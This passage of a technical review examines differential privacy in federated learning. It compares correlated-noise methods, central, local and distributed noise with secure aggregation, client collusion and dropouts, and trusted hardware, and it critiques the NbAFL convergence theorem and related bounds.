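e_t = z_t − Σ α_i m_i

and then replaces each m_i with r_i m_i + e_t, where α_i and r_i are constants it chose before training. Four buffers are enough to come within 0.001 units of the square-root method at 2,048 rounds.

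The methods compare as follows for 2,048 rounds, with each client taking part once.

| Method | What the server keeps for the noise | Noise-sized vectors combined in one round | Worst-round error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise on updates | nothing | 1 | 45.3 |
| Clean copy with fresh noise | the clean model | 1 | 45.3 |
| Basic tree aggregation | 11 vectors | up to 11 | up to 11.5 |
| Cancelling 97.8% of the last z | one vector or seed | 2 | 6.8 |
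| Square root | seeds | up to 2,048 | 3.49 |
| BLT, four buffers | 4 vectors | 5 | 3.49 |
| Numerically optimised matrix | seeds and 2.1 million coefficients | up to 2,048 | 3.18 |

For running sums in which each client takes part once, Pillutla and colleagues recommend the numerically optimised matrix if the server has the resources for it, and BLT otherwise. Their errors differ by about 10%, so BLT seems the sensible default for any large model.

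Banded matrices also save work. If C has non-zero entries only on its diagonal and the b − 1 diagonals below it, the server needs only the last b − 1 correlated noise vectors. When each client takes part once, using few bands gives poor results because the error grows roughly with √(T/b). But each contribution affects only b rows of CG, so if a client waits at least b rounds before returning, its contributions never overlap, and k appearances multiply the sensitivity by only √k. Banded matrices also combine well with random sampling, which is why Pillutla and colleagues still consider them a strong option in practice.

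With a banded inverse, the server instead subtracts fractions of only the last p − 1 values of z. The choice of fractions matters most when p is small. Cutting the square-root method down to p = 2 leaves λ = 1/2, which gives an error of about 26 units over 2,048 rounds, almost four times the error at λ = 0.978. *DP-λCGD* (2026) tunes λ and uses essentially no more memory than independent noise.

*Beyond Square Roots* (Kalinin, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to larger p. It replaces the square root with a power γ between 0 and 1, where a larger γ cancels more of the recent noise. For 2,048 rounds, its formula gives a γ of about 0.96 if the server uses only the last z, and 0.54 if it uses the last 63. The square root (γ = 0.5) is therefore a good choice only if the server can use enough past values of z.

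### When the model forgets old noise

The error of a running sum is only a proxy for the accuracy of the trained model. It counts noise from the first round at full strength until the end of training, but training can correct old noise along with other errors.

In the one-parameter model from the previous section, each round multiplies the old parameter by 0.9, so the error from independent noise on the updates settles at about 2.3 units instead of growing to 45. The square-root method, with its noise scaled for 2,048 rounds, gives about 2.1, so its almost thirteenfold advantage in running-sum error shrinks to less than 10%. Cancelling 60% of only the previous round's z gives a lower error than either, about 1.5. The running-sum error therefore greatly overstates the benefit of correlated noise when training corrects old noise quickly, and the server should match the cancellation to the speed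 of that correction.

### When clients take part more than once

All the errors in the table assume that each client takes part only once. If a client returns, its contributions can add up, and the server must scale the noise to their combined effect. Kalinin and colleagues give an exact rule for the sensitivity when each client takes part at most k times, at least b rounds apart. The rule applies to Toeplitz matrices C whose entries are non-negative and never increase down a column. The worst case is a client that takes part in rounds 1, b + 1, 2b + 1 and so on. The sensitivity is the length of the sum of the corresponding columns of C.

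Applying this rule to 2,000 rounds gives the following worst-round errors. The middle column shows the earlier example, in which phones wait 100 rounds before joining again.

| Method | Each client once | 20 times, 100 rounds apart | Every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise on updates | 45 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Clean copy with fresh noise | 45 | 536 | 51,700 |
| Square root | 3.5 | 32 | 2,980 |

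The clean copy does badly because a returning client shifts each later broadcast by the sum of all its contributions so far. The square-root method still has a sixfold advantage over independent noise for the phones, but does worse than independent noise if every client takes part in every round.

No other correlation would help when clients take part in every round. Suppose a client takes part k times and moves the model by one unit in the same direction each time. The last broadcast then moves by k units, so it needs at least k units of noise, however the server generates it. Independent noise gives an error of √(kT), so correlation can reduce the error by a factor of at most √(T/k). This limit is 10 for the phones and 1 when k = T.

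If every hospital in a consortium takes part in every round, correlated noise therefore cannot reduce the worst-round error under a client-level guarantee. It can still help under a record-level guarantee if each hospital works through its records in a fixed order, takes one gradient step per round and clips every record's gradient. With 20 passes of 100 rounds each, a patient's record is used 20 times, 100 rounds apart, as a phone is in the table. In NbAFL, each client trains on all its records in every round, so there is no such gap between uses of a record.

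## Who adds the noise, and whom the clients must trust

Either the server or the clients can generate the noise on the broadcast. The choice determines how much the server sees of each client's data and who must behave honestly for the privacy guarantee to hold. It also affects accuracy, because hiding each client's data from the server usually takes far more noise than protecting the broadcast alone.

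### Noise from the server

Under central DP, clients upload clipped updates without noise, and the server adds one draw of Gaussian noise to their sum. The broadcast then carries only as much noise as the privacy guarantee requires. But clients must trust the server to keep their uploads safe from hackers and its own staff, and to draw the noise correctly. Recipients can't easily check from the broadcasts whether it did, since an audit like the one done on backpropagation clipping requires training many models from scratch.

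Several servers can share the work so that clients need not trust any one of them completely. In *SoK*, a survey of systems that combine cryptography with differential privacy, Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann (2026) describe a design in which a separate server draws the noise, encrypts it and passes it to the servers that add up the updates. The separate server must never see the noised result, since it could subtract the noise. They estimate that this design adds about 10% to the running time. Servers can also draw the noise jointly through multi-party computation, a way of computing on data that no single party can read, so none of them knows the noise. In the survey's tests, this raised the time for one training step from 0.25 to 3.11 seconds.

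### Noise from each client alone

Under local DP, each client adds enough noise to protect its upload from everyone, including the server. If a client's data can change its upload by at most Δ and each client adds noise with standard deviation σ, a single upload has a privacy loss of μ = Δ/σ. One client's data can still change the sum of n uploads by at most Δ, but the noise in the sum has standard deviation √n·σ, so the privacy loss falls to μ/√n. Cyffers gives the same rule in terms of ε, where a local guarantee of ε becomes roughly ε/√n for the aggregate.

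With 100 clients and μ = 1 for each upload, the aggregate has μ = 0.1. At δ = 10⁻⁵, the exact conversion gives a local ε of about 4.4 and an aggregate ε of about 0.34, somewhat lower than the 0.44 the rule gives. The local and aggregate values describe the same training run with the same noise. Cyffers therefore warns against treating the smaller ε as evidence of a better algorithm, because it is smaller only under the assumption that the server is trustworthy.

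Local noise is excessive if only the downlink needs protection. To give the sum a privacy loss of μ, the server would add noise with standard deviation Δ/μ. If every client adds that much, the sum contains √n times as much noise, or ten times as much with 100 clients. In the average, server noise shrinks as 1/n but local noise only as 1/√n, so it takes 10,000 clients with local noise to match the accuracy of 100 clients with server noise. NbAFL falls between the two because its clients add only enough noise to protect the L uploads that an eavesdropper might catch, and the server adds any further noise the downlink needs.

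Capano and colleagues compared central and local noise by training a small image classifier on MNIST, with 100 of 1,000 clients in each round. The classifier was 92.3% accurate without differential privacy. At ε = 1, central noise reduced accuracy to 87.1% and local noise reduced it to 39.6%. Even at ε = 8, accuracy was 90.0% with central noise and 69.6% with local noise.

The clients could instead add just enough noise in total to protect the broadcast, but this would protect their individual uploads poorly. With 100 clients and μ = 0.3 for the broadcast, each upload has μ = 3. An attacker who starts from even odds could guess correctly at most 56% of the time from the broadcast, but up to 93% of the time from an upload. Such small shares of noise are therefore safe only if something else hides the uploads.

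### Noise in shares, with secure aggregation

Secure aggregation can hide each client's update from the server. In the standard protocol, each pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose client A holds 3, client B holds 5, their mask is 60, and all arithmetic wraps around at 100. A uploads 63. B uploads 45, because 5 − 60 = −55, which wraps around to 45. Neither upload by itself reveals anything about the client's value, but when the server adds the two, it gets 108, which wraps around to 8, the correct sum.

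Under distributed DP, each of N clients adds noise with variance σ²/N to its update before masking it. The noise in the sum then has variance σ², the same as if a trusted server had added it. The server never sees an individual update or the exact sum.

Masking works on whole numbers, so clients have to round their updates and draw whole-number noise. Drawing it from a normal distribution restricted to whole numbers is risky because the sum of the clients' shares doesn't follow exactly the same kind of distribution. Capano and colleagues note that with 10,000 clients and a standard deviation of 0.5 each, the bound on the privacy loss is a million times larger than for Skellam noise, which is the difference between two Poisson counts. The sum of Skellam shares is also Skellam noise, and with 16-bit numbers it matches the accuracy of ordinary Gaussian noise.

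Distributed DP is harder to combine with correlated noise because someone has to subtract part of the noise from earlier rounds, and the phones that drew it may be offline.

### Why secure aggregation is not enough by itself

Secure aggregation combines each client's update with many others. Because clients usually train on random batches of their records, the other clients' updates vary unpredictably and might hide any one record without added noise. In *Differentially Private Federated Learning without Noise Addition*, Zhang, Psounis and Avestimehr (2024) worked out when this randomness is enough for differential privacy.

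In one counterexample, three clients have updates whose last quarter is all zeros, while a fourth client's update has non-zero values there. The last quarter of the sum then comes entirely from the fourth client, so anyone who sees the sum can detect a change in that client's data. This could happen in a language model if only one client uses a rare word, because the other clients' updates leave the word's input vector unchanged.

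For ε to be finite, the randomness in the other clients' updates must be independent of the client being protected and cover every direction in which that client's update could change. Zhang and colleagues prove that secure aggregation gives differential privacy if this randomness is Gaussian and varies in all directions. Their bound on ε depends on the smallest variance in any direction, and is infinite if that variance is zero.

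Large models nearly always have directions in which the random choice of other records does not vary the aggregate. When each client takes one gradient step, the aggregate is a weighted sum of the gradients of individual records, and the random batches affect only the weights in that sum. In the NbAFL simulation, the 59,999 images besides the one under attack can vary the aggregate in at most 59,999 independent directions, but the network has 203,530 parameters. If the attacked image's gradient points even slightly outside those 59,999 directions, an attacker who knows the other data can recognise the image whenever it is in the batch. If clients train on all their records in every round, the batches supply no randomness. Zhang and colleagues conclude that clients still need to add noise, though the natural randomness might reduce the amount.

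### Clients that pool what they know

As in NbAFL, clients can subtract their own noise from the broadcast. If each of N clients contributes variance σ²/N and k of them collude, the remaining noise has variance

σ²(N − k)/N.

To keep the noise variance at σ² whichever k clients collude, each client must add noise with variance σ²/(N − k) instead of σ²/N. If nobody colludes, the total variance is then N/(N − k) times what the broadcast needs. Protecting against a single curious client (k = 1) raises the total variance by about 1% with 100 clients and doubles it with two.

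The table shows this for 100 clients, with the MNIST accuracy that Capano and colleagues measured at ε = 1. Variances are in units of σ².

| Colluding clients the noise can withstand | Variance each client adds | Total variance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (measured with central noise) | 0.01 | 1 | 87.1% |
| 50 | 0.02 | 2 | 80.0% |
| 99 | 1 | 100 | 15.2% |

To withstand 99 colluders, each client must add enough noise to protect itself alone, so the total noise should be the same as under local DP. But Capano and colleagues measured 15.2% here and 39.6% under local DP, and they attribute the gap to this arrangement adding more noise than local DP. Their formula doesn't give more noise than local DP for the same sensitivity, and at ε = 8 the order reverses, with 72.7% here and 69.6% under local DP. Differences in tuning or accounting probably explain part of the gap. Both are far worse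 than central noise at ε = 1.

Jiang, Wang and Chen (2022), in *Taming Client Dropout and Improving Efficiency for Distributed Differential Privacy*, consider large-scale collusion unlikely among phones. To control 1% of Apple's more than two billion active devices, an attacker would have to compromise about 20 million of them. In their protocol, allowing for collusion by 1% of the sampled clients adds at most about 1.5% to the variance. The argument assumes that the server can't invent clients, so honest clients need a way to verify each other's identities. It is also much weaker for a consortium of ten hospitals, where five colluding members would remove half the noise.

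Cryptography can stop clients from learning their own noise. In one family of protocols, each client receives several encrypted noise values that other clients drew, and picks one without being able to read it. The number of values to generate and encrypt grows with the number of clients and the number of choices each one gets. In the systems that Capano and colleagues surveyed, clients use such protocols only to protect a finished model, which requires running them just once.

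### Clients that drop out

When a phone loses its connection during a round, its share of the noise is lost too. Jiang and colleagues measured the effect using records of when real phones were available. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 for 150 rounds, sampling 16 of 100 particularly unreliable clients each round. They planned for ε = 6, but the missing noise raised it to 8.6. Stopping training when the privacy budget ran out kept ε at 6, but in their tests it left accuracy 19% to 29% lower than training without privacy.

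Most research on dropouts in secure aggregation addresses a different problem, which is that a missing client's masks no longer cancel and the server can't read the sum. *Fundamental Limits of Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts in Federated Learning* (2026) notes that protocols generally rely on related random keys held by the users, since nobody knows in advance who will drop out. In the standard protocol, the surviving clients use their pieces of each client's secrets to help the server remove the leftover masks.

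*DISAGG* (Mehmood, Tatsis and colleagues, 2026) uses no masks. Each client splits its update into coded pieces and sends one to each member of a small committee of clients. Each committee member adds up the pieces it receives, and the server reconstructs the total from enough of these partial sums. The protocol tolerates a set fraction of dropouts, but the total includes only the surviving clients' uploads and therefore only their noise, so distributed DP still needs a separate remedy for the missing noise.

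The simplest remedy is for every client to add more noise from the start. To withstand k colluders and s dropouts among N clients, Capano and colleagues set each client's noise variance to σ²/(N − k − s). With 100 clients, 10 colluders and 20 dropouts, this is σ²/70, so a round in which everyone stays has 43% more variance than necessary. *DP-Hype* (2025) uses the same approach for dropouts alone. However, the number of dropouts is hard to predict. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, assuming that half the clients would drop out worked almost perfectly on CIFAR-10 but reduced accuracy by 16% on CIFAR-100.

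Jiang and colleagues therefore let the server remove the excess noise once it knows which clients stayed. Suppose there are four clients, up to two may drop out, and the target variance is 1. Each client adds noise of total variance 1/2 in three separate pieces, with variances 1/4, 1/12 and 1/6.

- If nobody drops out, the server removes the pieces of 1/12 and 1/6 from every update, which leaves 4 × 1/4 = 1.
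- If one client drops out, it removes only the pieces of 1/6, which leaves 3 × (1/4 + 1/12) = 1.
- If two drop out, it removes nothing, and 2 × 1/2 = 1 remains.

A client reveals a piece of noise by sending the short random seed that generated it. Other clients hold backup shares of the seed in case the client drops out before sending it.

A dishonest server could pretend that fewer clients had dropped out to remove more noise. If the system tolerates 60% dropouts, this could leave as little as 40% of the target variance. To prevent this, each client signs the round number when it uploads, and the others check the signatures before they reveal any seeds.

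Dropouts can also leave too much noise in the result. In *An Accurate, Scalable and Verifiable Protocol for Federated Differentially Private Averaging* (2020), pairs of users add noise terms that cancel each other, so if one user drops out, the partner's term remains. A partner that has not yet published its value can remove the term. Each user exchanges noise with enough others to preserve privacy even if some of them drop out.

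In *Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation*, Wei, Nait-Abdesselam and Jammine (2026) have clients add local-DP noise before splitting their updates among several servers. Dropouts are harmless because each client adds full local noise and doesn't depend on noise from the others. They report much better accuracy than with local DP alone, but splitting an update doesn't change the sum, so the two methods should be equally accurate at the same noise per client.

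### Trusted hardware on the server

Trusted execution environments (TEEs) let a server add central noise without requiring clients to trust its operator. A TEE is a protected area of a computer that keeps its memory secret from the operator and can prove to outsiders which program it is running. In *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) describe such a system, which Google now uses to train models for its Android keyboard, Gboard.

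In this system, phones encrypt their training data and upload it once, instead of training on it themselves. Each upload includes a policy that lists the exact programs allowed to process the data. A key service, which itself runs in TEEs, releases the decryption keys only to those programs. The policy and the code go into a public log, so outside experts can check that the program adds the right noise before it releases a model. In Google's earlier system, phone owners could, with considerable effort, inspect the software on their own devices, but they could not verify what the server did.

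A phone that goes offline after uploading does not reduce the noise, and no phone knows any of the noise. If the program crashed and then repeated a round whose result it had already released, it would publish the same data with fresh noise, and an observer could average the two versions to reduce the noise. The key service therefore allows a restart only from a point after the last release. For example, if a program publishes a model every 10 rounds and fails during round 206, it can resume from the state saved after any of rounds 200 to 205.

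In a live test, an English model trained this way matched the existing one on measures such as typing speed, and its privacy loss in zero-concentrated DP was 0.215 instead of 0.641. μ correspondingly fell from 1.13 to 0.66, so an attacker who starts from even odds can guess correctly at most 63% of the time instead of 71%.

Better scheduling accounts for much of the improvement. Because the uploads arrive before training starts, the program can space out each phone's contributions. Over 5,000 rounds, a phone's data appeared at most three times, at least 1,822 rounds apart. In the old system, it could appear up to eight times, as few as 561 rounds apart. The noise multiplier needed for the same guarantee fell from 9.54 to 5.16.

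The drawback is that raw data leaves the phone, though encrypted, and its owner has to trust the chip makers' security. *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks* (2026) identifies side channels, indirect signals that a program gives off while it runs, that an insider at Google could exploit to get around the differential-privacy guarantee. It proposes fixes, including adding noise to what leaks. Daly and colleagues have so far used the system only for models with up to 10 million parameters.

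### Hiding the intermediate models from clients

Google's new system does all the training on the server, so phones don't need the intermediate models. Clients that train locally normally have to decrypt every broadcast. A trusted execution environment (TEE) on each client's machine could decrypt the model, train it and encrypt the result without showing any of it to the machine's owner. Intel's OpenFL already supports this, mainly to protect valuable models and to let the server check that clients ran the right code.

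If every client used such hardware, only the final model would have to become public, and a last-model guarantee could apply where the loss function meets the guarantee's conditions. But the owner has unlimited physical access to the machine, and a single break-in would expose every broadcast the machine received. It is therefore safer to choose noise that protects the whole sequence of models and to treat the hardware as an additional barrier.

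Clients can also send their encrypted data to several servers, which train the model through multi-party computation without decrypting it. This hides the intermediate models from both clients and servers, provided the servers don't collude. In Capano and colleagues' MNIST tests, this approach reached 95.6% accuracy at ε = 1, compared with 87.1% for federated training with central noise, because the servers could train on the pooled data. Processing a single batch of 500 images took about 20 minutes.

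## How noise on the broadcast changes convergence

Each round of training removes part of the model's error, and the noise on the broadcast adds some back. Once these amounts are equal, further rounds no longer improve the model. The remaining error depends on the variance of the noise, the number of parameters and how quickly training reduces error. Wei and colleagues proved a convergence theorem of this general form for NbAFL. Their theorem understates the squared length of the noise by a factor of about 16,000 in their own simulation, even if their sensitivity is right. Its main conclusions still hold in a corrected version.

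### An example with an exact solution

Suppose all clients have the same loss, F(w) = (a/2)‖w − w*‖², where w* is the best model and a is the curvature. In NbAFL, each client minimises this loss plus the proximal term (μ/2)‖w − v‖², where v is the last broadcast. Setting the gradient to zero gives

w = (a·w* + μv)/(a + μ),

so the client's new error, w − w*, is r = μ/(a + μ) times the error of the broadcast it received. If μ = 4a, then r = 0.8 and each round removes 20% of the error. The next broadcast adds a noise vector n, so the error e follows

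e_{t+1} = r·e_t + n_{t+1}.

The noise has mean zero and is independent of everything before it, so on average the squared lengths add. If each of the d parameters gets noise with standard deviation σ, the expected squared error after T rounds is

E‖e_T‖² = r^{2T}‖e_0‖² + dσ²(1 − r^{2T})/(1 − r²).

The ‖e_0‖² term is the initial error that training has not yet removed. The rest is accumulated noise, which levels off at dσ²/(1 − r²), or about 2.8dσ² at r = 0.8. Further training cannot bring the error below that floor with this much noise per round.

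For a fixed privacy guarantee, the noise variance in each round grows as T² under NbAFL's rule and as T under exact accounting, where T is the number of rounds. The table shows the best T for r = 0.8 and an initial error of 1, assuming σ = 0.001 meets the guarantee for a single round.

| Parameters, d | Best T and squared error, variance growing as T² | Best T and squared error, variance growing as T |
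|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 rounds, 0.039 | 17 rounds, 0.0052 |
| 1,000 | 6 rounds, 0.16 | 11 rounds, 0.038 |
| 10,000 | 3 rounds, 0.45 | 6 rounds, 0.22 |

With 100 parameters, exact accounting reduces the final error by a factor of more than seven. With 360,000 parameters, the noise from a single round has a squared length of 0.36, which equals the amount the round removes from the initial squared error (1 − 0.64). At that size or larger, no number of rounds improves on the starting model under either rule.

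Real networks are less sensitive to d than this, because their loss is nearly flat in many directions. Noise with variance σ² in a direction with curvature a adds only aσ²/2 to the expected loss. But in a flat direction the gradient does little to pull the parameter back, so the noise accumulates. As the curvature approaches zero, the long-run increase in expected loss per direction approaches μσ²/4 rather than zero. Flat directions therefore help a short run much more than a long one.

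The floor also depends on the proximal constant μ. With the published noise, which doesn't depend on μ, raising μ from 4a to 9a slows the clients down (r = 0.9) and lifts the floor from 2.8 to 5.3 times dσ². With the repaired sensitivity for convex losses, which is proportional to 1/μ, the same change cuts the noise variance about fivefold and lowers the floor to about 1.0 times the original dσ². In that case, a larger μ requires more rounds but can produce a better model.

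### NbAFL's convergence theorem

For losses that are not simple parabolas, Wei and colleagues bound the expected gap F(w_T) − F(w*) between the loss of the final broadcast and the lowest possible loss. They assume the following:

- Every client's loss F_i is convex.
- The loss satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, F(w) − F(w*) ≤ ‖∇F(w)‖²/(2l) for some l > 0. In words, the gradient is small only where the loss is close to its minimum.
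- The loss changes by at most β, and its gradient by at most ρ, per unit of distance.
- Each client's gradient stays within a fixed distance of the overall gradient. From this they derive a dissimilarity constant B, such that the mean squared length of the clients' gradients is at most B²‖∇F‖².

The proof follows the loss through one round. Because the gradient changes slowly, the loss after a step is at most the old loss, plus the gradient times the step, plus ρ/2 times the squared length of the step. The step consists of the clients' average movement and the noise n. A client's movement is at most ‖∇F_i‖/μ, since the proximal term holds it back, and B turns the clients' gradients into the overall one. The result is their Lemma 3:

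E[F(w_{t+1}) − F(w_t)] ≤ λ₂‖∇F‖² + λ₁‖∇F‖·E‖n‖ + λ₀E‖n‖²,

with λ₀ = ρ/2, λ₁ = (1 + ρB)/μ and λ₂ = −1/μ + ρB/μ² + ρB²/(2μ²).

Training makes progress only if λ₂ is negative, which requires μ > ρB(1 + B/2). The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition then guarantees that a large remaining gap comes with a large gradient and therefore a large improvement. Without noise, each round multiplies the gap by at most P = 1 + 2lλ₂, which is below 1. Adding up the noise from T rounds gives Theorem 2:

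E[F(w_T) − F(w*)] ≤ P^T·Θ + (κ₁T/ε + κ₀T²/ε²)(1 − P^T),

where Θ is the initial gap. The constants κ₁ and κ₀ contain everything else about the noise, including the number of clients and the number of records each one holds.

This rate can be very slow. If all clients have the same loss (B = 1), P is smallest at μ = 3ρ, where it equals 1 − l/(3ρ). If the loss is 100 times as steeply curved in one direction as in another, so that ρ/l = 100, the theorem guarantees a tenfold reduction in the gap only after about 690 rounds. Real training may be much faster than this bound.

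Wei and colleagues conclude that their convergence bound falls as either ε or the number of clients grows, and that for given values of both there is a best number of rounds.

### Parameters in place of clients

The noise vector has one entry for each of the model's d parameters, so its mean squared length is dσ_A². The proof mistakenly uses Nσ_A², where N is the number of clients, so the bound doesn't depend on the size of the model. In the simulation, N is 50 and d is 203,530, so this error alone makes the squared length about 4,070 times too small.

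The constants in the preprint's bound contain another error, because the proof sets the sensitivity of the broadcast to 1/N instead of 2C/(mN). The 2020 journal version has a bound of the same form. As Talaei and Izadi quote it, its constants now include the clipping bound C but still lack the factor of 2, which becomes 4 after squaring.

The table gives the squared length of the noise for the simulation with 50 clients, 1,200 records per client, 25 rounds, ε = 50 and δ = 0.01. The values include a common factor of c²T²/ε² that the formulas omit.

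| Version | Formula | Value in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Journal version | C²/(m²N) | 0.00000003C² |
| Talaei and Izadi | 4C²/(m²N) | 0.00000013C² |
| With d in the right place | 4C²d/(m²N²) | 0.00055C² |
| Also with the sensitivity that clipping proves | 4C²d/N² | 790C² |

The last value makes the theorem's bound too loose to be useful for this simulation. If the loss has a gradient that changes by at most ρ per unit of distance and a minimum inside the clipping ball, the gap between the loss and its minimum is at most 2ρC² anywhere in the ball. The noise from a single round adds ρ/2 times 790C², or 395ρC², to the bound, which is nearly 200 times that maximum gap. Training might still do better than the bound, but the theorem doesn't show that it will.

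### The two published comments

Rajkumar and colleagues' correction to the sensitivity changes the noise and therefore both constants in the theorem. They derive the tightest bound that holds for every loss function, which for clipped parameters is the safe value of 2C. The noise term then no longer depends on the number of records per client, as in the last row of the table. More data per client may still improve the model, but it doesn't reduce the noise without a further assumption about the loss.

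Talaei and Izadi object to the proof of convergence itself. In their view, Wei and colleagues apply the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition in the wrong direction, because it bounds the squared gradient from below and the proof needs an upper bound. They replace ‖∇F‖² with its maximum, β², and obtain

Θ + λ₂β²T + terms for the noise.

The objection does not account for the sign of λ₂, which is negative whenever training makes progress. A lower bound on ‖∇F‖² then gives the upper bound on λ₂‖∇F‖² that the proof requires, so the original step is correct. The replacement fails in this case because multiplying ‖∇F‖² ≤ β² by a negative λ₂ reverses the inequality and gives a lower bound.

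A one-parameter example confirms this. Take the loss w²/2, start at w = 1, and let μ = 4 with no noise. On the interval between −1 and 1, ρ, l, B and β can all be 1, so λ₂ ≈ −0.156. After two rounds the true gap is 0.205. The original theorem gives an upper bound of 0.236, but the replacement gives 0.188, which is too low. After four rounds the replacement gives −0.125, which is impossible because the gap can't be negative. If λ₂ is positive, the replacement is valid, but it exceeds the initial gap and so doesn't show that training helps.

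Talaei and Izadi are right about a different constant, λ₁. It should be 1 + ρB/μ because the server adds noise directly to the model, without dividing it by μ. In the one-parameter example, λ₁ is then 1.25, while the published formula gives 0.5. They also restore the missing factor of 2 in the sensitivity, but they still use N instead of d.

### A simpler bound and its limits

The term with λ₁ is in fact unnecessary. Fresh noise has mean zero whatever the current model is, so it is as likely to push the model down the slope as up, and its product with the gradient averages to zero. Only the squared noise remains. The same argument as in Theorem 2 then gives

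E[F(w_T) − F(w*)] ≤ P^T·Θ + (ρ/2)·dσ_A²·(1 − P^T)/(1 − P).

This has the same form as the exact solution. For the parabola with μ = 4a, it gives a floor of 1.6a·dσ_A²; the true value is 1.4a·dσ_A².

Dropping λ₁ also removes β, which resolves a contradiction in the assumptions. If the gradient never exceeds β, the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition implies that the gap between the loss and its minimum is at most β²/(2l) everywhere. But a convex function that isn't constant has no upper bound, so the original assumptions, taken literally, hold only for a constant loss. They can hold inside a bounded region, but Gaussian noise will sometimes move the model outside it.

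The proof leaves out clipping, so it covers only runs in which the norm of every client's parameters stays below C. It also requires a finite B in the dissimilarity condition, which rules out most federations whose clients have different data. At the overall minimum, ∇F = 0 because the clients' gradients cancel, but the individual gradients usually aren't zero, so no finite B can satisfy the condition there.

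The difference matters even without noise. Suppose two equally weighted clients have losses w²/2 and 2(w − 1)². Their average loss is lowest at w = 0.8. With μ = 4, the first client moves to 0.8w and the second to (1 + w)/2, and repeated averaging converges to w ≈ 0.714. Noise would then scatter the broadcasts around 0.714 instead of 0.8.

With these restrictions, the three conclusions fare as follows.

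A larger ε does lower the floor, and by more than the original theorem suggests when the noise is small. Doubling ε divides the floor by four, whereas the superfluous term κ₁T/ε would only halve. (This is for the published noise formula, which does not provide the stated guarantee at large ε.)

More clients also help if they bring their own data. When the server has to add noise, the floor then falls as 1/N². Splitting a fixed dataset among more clients would not change the noise on the broadcast under the published sensitivity, because that noise depends on mN, the total number of records. Under the safe sensitivity, splitting the dataset does reduce the noise, but each client trains on less data.

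The exact solution shows that the best number of rounds is a compromise between unfinished training and noise. In Wei and colleagues' simulations, the loss also falls and then rises as the planned number of rounds increases. They prove that the bound curves upwards in T only if N and ε are large enough. Under heavy noise, the best choice can be not to train at all. The bound is also a poor guide to the best number of rounds because it requires values of ρ, l and B that nobody knows for a neural network, so Wei and colleagues had to estimate them.

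### Downlinks with radio noise

Engineers have studied noisy broadcasts outside privacy research because radio channels distort signals. *Convergence of Federated Learning over a Noisy Downlink* (Mohammadi Amiri, Gündüz and colleagues, 2020) analyses a server that transmits the model's parameters as an analogue signal without error correction. Each device receives the model with its own random error, trains from that copy for τ steps and returns only the change. The server adds the average change to its clean copy of the model.

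For strongly convex losses, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues bound the squared distance from the best model with a recursion. Each round multiplies the previous bound by a factor below 1 and adds several terms. One of these terms is inversely proportional to the number of devices and the transmission power, and it does not shrink with the step size. They conclude that the loss can't reach its minimum, even if the step size falls to zero.

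An upper bound that stays above zero does not prove that the error does too. With a step size of zero, the model would not change at all, yet the recursion would still add the same amount in every round. The bound grows without limit as the step size approaches zero. For a quadratic loss, the true error vanishes in that limit, because the noise only perturbs the gradient and small enough steps average the perturbations out.

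For other losses, a floor can remain. Suppose a loss in one parameter w has its minimum at 0 and a curvature of 1 to the right but 0.1 to the left. If the received parameter is too high or too low by s with equal probability, the average gradient is zero at w = −0.82s. Training settles there however small the steps are, because an error toward the steep side changes the gradient more than an equal error toward the shallow side.

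Upadhyay and Hashemi (2023), in *Improved Convergence Analysis and SNR Control Strategies for Federated Learning*, compare noise on the two channels without assuming convexity. In their simplest model, gradient descent with step size η computes each gradient at a noisy copy of the parameters (downlink noise) and then adds noise to the gradient (uplink noise). Let D² and U² be the mean squared lengths of the downlink and uplink noise, and s² the variance from training on random batches. Over T rounds, the average squared gradient is at most

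2Θ/(ηT) + ηρs² + ρ²D² + ηρU².

With a step size proportional to 1/√T, every term shrinks as 1/√T except the downlink noise term, which stays constant. Upadhyay and Hashemi therefore recommend reducing the uplink noise by a factor proportional to √k by round k, and the downlink noise by a factor proportional to k, which makes both contributions negligible. Their formula would preserve the overall 1/√T rate even with constant uplink noise and a downlink variance that falls only as 1/√k.

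Uplink noise has an advantage only when it is multiplied by η. Their federated algorithm, like NbAFL, adds the noise after the step size has been applied. A smaller step size then increases the long-run error, because training corrects the accumulated noise more slowly. The next table shows this for a quadratic loss, giving the long-run squared error of the server's model as a multiple of the squared noise in one round.

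| Error removed per round | Noise stays in the model | Clients receive noisy copies of a clean model |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.8 | 0.11 |
| 2% | 25 | 0.010 |

Differential privacy changes this comparison, which otherwise strongly favors keeping a clean copy of the model. If each client takes part once in 25 rounds, the clean-copy design needs 25 times the noise variance. At 20% per round, its broadcasts then have a squared error of about 28 on the table's scale, compared with 2.8 if the noise stays in the model.

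Radio noise also differs from privacy noise in that each device receives a different error. Averaging the devices' updates reduces the effect of these errors, which is why the number of devices appears in the bound by Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues. Averaging doesn't reduce privacy noise on the broadcast, because that noise is the same for every device. It has to be the same, since colluding devices could otherwise average their copies of the model and remove much of the noise. They could do this with radio noise, so the "additional data privacy" that Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues attribute to their analogue downlink falls well short of a guarantee. An eavesdropper with a better antenna would also receive less noise.

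A server cannot reduce privacy noise by transmitting with more power. *Federated Learning over Noisy Channels* (2021) shows that a radio system sending whole models can keep the convergence rate of noise-free training only if the ratio of signal power to noise power grows in proportion to t², where t is the round number. If the system sends only the differences between successive models, a constant ratio is enough. The two requirements are consistent if the differences shrink as 1/t, because at a constant ratio the noise shrinks with them. Privacy noise is proportional to the sensitivity, so it can shrink in the same way only if the clients' greatest possible influence on the model shrinks too.

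### The smallest error any method can reach

A convergence bound for one algorithm leaves open whether a better algorithm would need less noise. *Statistical Limits and Efficient Algorithms for Differentially Private Federated Learning* addresses this for models with strongly convex expected losses, such as some regressions. Write μ_G for the parameter of Gaussian differential privacy, to distinguish it from the proximal constant. For N clients with m records each, the lowest squared error that any method can guarantee is, up to constants and logarithms,

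d/(Nm) + d²/(N·m²·μ_G²).

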